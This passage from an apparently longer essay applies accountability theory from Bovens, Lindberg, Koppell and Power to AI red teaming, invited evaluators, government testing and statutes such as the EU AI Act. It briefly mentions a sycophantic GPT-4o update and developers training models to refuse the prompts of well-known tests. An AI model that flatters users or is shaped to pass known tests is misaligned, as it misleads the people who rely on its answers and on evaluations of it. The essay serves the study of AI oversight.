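Lindberg accuses Bovens and his Utrecht colleagues of reinventing an existing concept. Political scientists had long described accountability as a relationship between a principal, who delegates power, and an agent, who uses it. He thinks that calling them a "forum" and an "actor" adds nothing and makes accountability harder to distinguish from other limits on power. In an earlier paper, *Accountability*, Lindberg (2009) listed some of those limits, including public shame, economic pressure and violence. If a hostile headline counts as a consequence, shame starts to look like accountability, and researchers studying whether accountability makes AI safer will group together things that work quite differently.

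Bovens's definition partly answers this criticism. Bad publicity can supply its seventh element, possible consequences for the actor, but the definition also requires an obligation to explain and a forum that can ask questions. Lindberg doesn't exclude shame entirely, since his own list of types includes "reputational" accountability, in which an organisation's standing among its peers suffers. The criticism is still a useful warning against treating bad publicity as proof that somebody has held a developer to account.

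People can also agree that a developer should be accountable and want different things from it. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, found this problem at ICANN, the organisation that administers the internet's address directory, and separated five meanings of the word:

- Transparency: the organisation reveals what it has done.
- Liability: it faces consequences.
- Controllability: it does what those in charge of it want.
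- Responsibility: it follows the rules.
- Responsiveness: it meets people's needs and demands.

A developer could publish every red-team finding and follow its own weak safety framework exactly, yet face no penalty for the harm it causes and ignore complaints. It would be transparent and, by its own rules, responsible, but neither liable nor responsive. Its investors may find it perfectly controllable if it does what they want. Koppell argues that conflicting expectations of this kind make organisations less effective, and calls the condition "multiple accountabilities disorder".

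In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality that an organisation has, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can hold the organisation to account whether it is virtuous or not. He places Koppell among the writers who treat it as a virtue. OpenAI showed some of this virtue when it promptly explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update and admitted a mistake. But there was no mechanism by which outsiders could make OpenAI answer a follow-up question, and a company's future managers may be less willing to answer voluntarily.

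### The seven elements in five arrangements

The table applies Bovens's seven elements to five ways of testing AI. For in-house testing, the actors are the managers who decide on a release, and the forum is their superiors, up to the board. In the other columns, the actor is the developer. "Invited evaluators" refers to the embedded assessments of 2026, and the last column refers to the EU's AI Act.

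| Element | In-house testing | Invited evaluators | Public exercises | Government testing by agreement | Testing under a statute with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obligation | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Explanation and justification | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Actor's own conduct | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Questions | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
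| Judgement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Consequences | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

In-house testing scores well because employees have to answer their superiors. Explanation gets only a "partly" because a superior may never ask why a manager ignored a finding. The consequences also depend on the company's own rules, since a board can dismiss an executive but a safety committee may only be able to make recommendations. Even seven full marks in this column would show only that managers are accountable to their company, and the company itself might not be accountable to anyone.

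Invited evaluators get partial marks because their contracts let the developer limit access to staff and records, leave the findings unanswered, and decline to renew. Any consequences depend on other people acting on the report. The "yes" for conduct is for evaluators who can examine how a company operates, as METR did when it compared Anthropic's public and private estimates. An evaluator who can only send prompts would get a "no".

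Public exercises, such as the one at DEF CON, get a "no" in the first row because the participants are a crowd, not a body a developer could report to. Judgement is partial because participants judge a model's answers but not the company, and consequences are partial because bad publicity may not follow.

Government testers also rely on voluntary agreements. They can ask questions but can't insist on answers, and the agreements don't require developers to justify a release. They examine a company's safeguards, which are part of its conduct, but not necessarily its managers' decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't certify models as safe, so it judges particular risks more than the developer's overall behaviour. These testers can't penalise companies themselves, but they work for governments that have power over companies. Bovens calls this kind of relationship accountability "in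 the shadow of hierarchy". The threat of government action is fairly strong in the United States, where the government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch.

Only the cells for explanation and consequences are doubtful for the EU's Act. The Commission can demand documents and information, which isn't quite the same as demanding reasons, but a developer will have to give reasons if it wants to avoid restrictions on its model. The Act provides for legal consequences, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. California's law also has penalties, but the state has no dedicated power to demand answers, so a column for California would have a weaker entry for questions.

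Bovens requires all seven elements for accountability, so the cells can't be added up to score how accountable each arrangement is. Only testing under a statute, in the last column, makes the developer itself fully accountable, at least on paper. Invited evaluation comes closest among the voluntary arrangements, and a law that made developers accept evaluators and answer them would provide most of what it lacks.

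### Three standards for judging accountability

An arrangement can have all seven elements and achieve little, while a weaker one does some good. Bovens therefore proposed three standards, each based on a different purpose. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, turned them into practical questions, which are roughly these:

- Democratic: do elected representatives learn what the actor has done, and can they get it to change course?
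- Constitutional: does the forum have enough power to investigate, a reason to use that power, and penalties that would deter abuse?
- Learning: does the actor get accurate and timely feedback, discuss it with the people affected, and improve as a result?

They applied these questions to the boards that oversee eight Dutch government agencies, interviewing about 40 people. The boards met roughly every two months and had strong formal powers, which they hardly ever used. They could demand access to an agency's records and buildings, and some could question employees in private. In practice, the boards acted as sparring partners for managers, who valued their advice, and usually sided with the agency when it clashed with the minister.

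Bovens and colleagues concluded that the boards did well on learning but poorly on the other two standards. In 2004 a scandal broke over the social security agency's spending on its new head office. Its board had approved the general guidelines for the move but had not monitored how managers followed them. One interviewee said it was "only when something goes wrong that you realize that they are of no help". A developer's safety committee could easily end up like these boards, and so could an evaluator who has spent years in the developer's office.

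These standards were designed for governments but can be adapted to developers. The democratic question is then whether elected representatives can influence a developer's decisions that put the public at risk, and the constitutional question is whether anybody can stop the company from abusing its control of a powerful technology.

Developers learn most from in-house testing. OpenAI started adding checks for sycophancy within days of the GPT-4o update. Developers also learn a lot from invited evaluators and government testers, because these testers notice things that insiders miss and can explain them to engineers. Public exercises bring in people with different knowledge, but often end before anybody has discussed a fix with the participants. A statute can support learning by requiring developers to keep good records, though it can also make their staff more guarded.

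The constitutional standard is much harder to meet. An in-house team works for the people it would have to restrain. Invited evaluators can expose an abuse if the company has given them enough access, but they can't punish it. Participants in a public exercise can't demand the records, and government testers have no powers of their own. Only the statute gives a forum both the right to investigate and a penalty to deter further abuse.

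Anybody can take part in public exercises, which makes them look the most democratic, but participants don't control what happens afterwards. Elected representatives have no regular role in invited or in-house testing. Government testers at least report to people voters can remove, though voters may never see the findings. A statute is more democratic because legislators decide what developers owe the public. That advantage shrinks when the law lets each developer write its own safety framework, as the American state laws do.

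Testing meets the learning standard well because the developer can use a finding even if nobody else sees it. An engineer can read the transcript of a card-number leak and start fixing the problem, and her employer usually wants her to. The other two standards require somebody to have power over the developer. A parliament may decide after seeing a transcript that it needs such power, but it can only get it by passing a law.

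Organisations can also learn the wrong lessons from being assessed. Bovens and colleagues describe an "accountability trap", in which organisations get better at meeting their assessors' requirements without getting better at their work. A developer that trains a model to refuse the prompts in a well-known test may fall into this trap. Also, only the company involved learns from private testing, whereas Bovens wants public accountability to teach others in the same position. After OpenAI patched a flaw that leaked training data, Google released models with the same flaw.

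### Does testing give developers cover?

Some critics think testing can make developers less accountable. Suppose a company invites a red team, chooses which harms the team will look for and decides what counts as a failure. The team reports three flaws, and the company fixes two and announces that independent experts have tested its model. The public benefits from the two fixes, but a legislator who had been considering strict rules may now drop them because the testing seems to work.

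Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, warn that red teaming could become a "rubber stamp" for the industry's products. They say much depends on who sets the targets, picks the team and defines success. If the company does all three, it controls how it is held accountable. A hospital chatbot might pass a test by AI engineers but fail one by people who represent neglected groups of patients.

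In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued that companies can treat required testing and documentation of their AI systems as a routine expense, while a ban on a harmful practice might force them to change their business. The institute also objected that audits leave much of the work of finding harm to researchers and affected communities, who have the least money for it. It contrasted open-ended audits with an Australian regulator's investigation of the travel website Trivago, in which the regulator had a defined legal standard to apply.

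The institute cites *The Audit Society* (1997), in which the accounting professor Michael Power argued that audits can become rituals that reassure people more reliably than they inform them. Auditors often check an organisation's system of controls rather than the work itself, so the organisation learns to keep a system that is easy to audit. An AI company could likewise keep impeccable records of its red-team meetings even if those meetings never changed a release.

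Some campaigners for strict AI laws also argue that the burden of proof should fall on developers. A developer can now release a model unless a tester shows that it is dangerous, but they think the developer should have to show that it is safe. Because red teaming can't prove safety, a test that finds nothing proves much less than the public may think, yet the release still goes ahead.

These objections are serious, but the campaigners are partly blaming testers for a rule the testers didn't make. Without a law that requires approval, a company can release a model whether or not anybody tests it. The United States changed the burden of proof for medicines through legislation. In 1938, after a toxic medicine killed about 100 people, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it required them to show that the drugs worked. A similar law for AI would need tests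 that a regulator could trust, so evaluators who develop those tests now are helping to make such a law possible.

Recent events only partly support the fear that testing crowds out regulation. Outside testing and the number of laws have both grown since 2023, and METR's report on Anthropic led a British parliamentary committee to demand more information. But the voluntary White House accord relies heavily on auditors the companies hire. Nobody knows what legislators would have done without testing to reassure them.

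Fazelpour and colleagues would keep red teaming, but they want developers to disclose how they made these choices, with independent oversight and, in some cases, democratic input. That would answer much of the complaint about companies choosing their own judges, but it would not settle what level of risk is acceptable. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) argues that accountability mainly serves to check whether people have followed standards that society has already settled. Lechterman thinks it can still expose flagrant wrongdoing before standards are settled, and that the accounts people give can help regulators write better ones. A company that uses its test results to argue that no standards are needed is mistaken, because standards are needed to judge those results.

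### Do penalties discourage candour?

The opposite worry is that consequences will make testing less useful. If a finding can lead to a fine, testers may soften their reports, managers may stop asking difficult questions, and companies may invite fewer outsiders. Bovens and colleagues recognise this conflict between the constitutional and learning standards. A forum needs to be strong enough to make people anticipate its judgement, but "safe" enough that they don't spend their energy defending themselves. They also describe accountability overload, which becomes more likely when forums take too much of an organisation's time, contradict each other, or set standards far beyond anybody's good practice.

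A good argument against fining a developer for every flaw it reports is that the fines can encourage it to hide flaws. Suppose the fine is $1 million for a flaw that the developer reports itself and $10 million for one that it hides, and the regulator discovers 5% of hidden flaws. The expected fine for hiding a flaw is then $500,000, half the fine for reporting it. If the regulator fines only hidden flaws, reporting costs less in fines than hiding, however small the chance of discovery.

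Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. If a pilot files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. This gives pilots a reason to be candid about mistakes that others can learn from, while the regulator can still punish deliberate misconduct.

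Lindberg's fifth condition suggests a similar rule for AI. A law could penalise a developer for concealing a serious finding or refusing to explain how it responded, but not for the finding itself. The chatbot company would then be much safer telling a regulator that its red team had found a leak than saying nothing. It would still owe compensation to customers whose card numbers had leaked, and the regulator could punish it separately for releasing a product it knew was dangerous.

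An engineer may still speak less freely to an evaluator who reports to a regulator, even when the law protects honest mistakes. It may help to have different people handle evaluation and enforcement, with evaluators discussing problems informally and passing on only serious or unresolved ones. But a wholly safe forum may fail to stop bad decisions. The Dutch boards had open and respectful conversations with managers but did not prevent the spending on the new head office.

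### Are publicity and lost customers enough?

Private companies already face some consequences without new laws. Mueller (2009), in *ICANN, Inc*, lists three ways of holding them accountable: through their shareholders or members, through competition that lets people take their business elsewhere, and through outside regulation or supervision. If a test finding becomes public, it can help with the first two, since shareholders may ask why a product is unsafe and a shop may buy a different chatbot.

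Publicity can influence an organisation even if few customers leave. In the Netherlands, school inspectors publish their reports online, with figures that let parents compare similar schools. Bovens found little evidence that many parents changed schools or complained because of the reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Public rankings of AI models could have a similar effect on developers. However, the rankings come from private organisations, which see much less of the companies they rank than official inspectors see of schools.

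Competition can punish a company by taking away its customers, without making it explain anything. The shop that cancels its contract doesn't learn why the product manager ignored the leak, and the developer may conclude that the shop left because of the price. Competition also helps mainly the people who buy the product. Lechterman mentions a similar complaint about the World Bank, that it answers well to the governments that authorise it and badly to the people its decisions affect.

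Publicity's effect as a punishment also depends on how much the public sees. A developer that can redact the most informative evidence from an evaluator's report, as Anthropic did with METR's, has some control over how severe that punishment is. Publicity is still enough to satisfy Bovens's seventh element in some cases, particularly when a finding is clear, the product has good substitutes and its customers are the people at risk. The leaking chatbot might meet all three conditions. If a model helped somebody build a weapon, the victims probably wouldn't be its customers, so they would need a forum that also serves non-customers.
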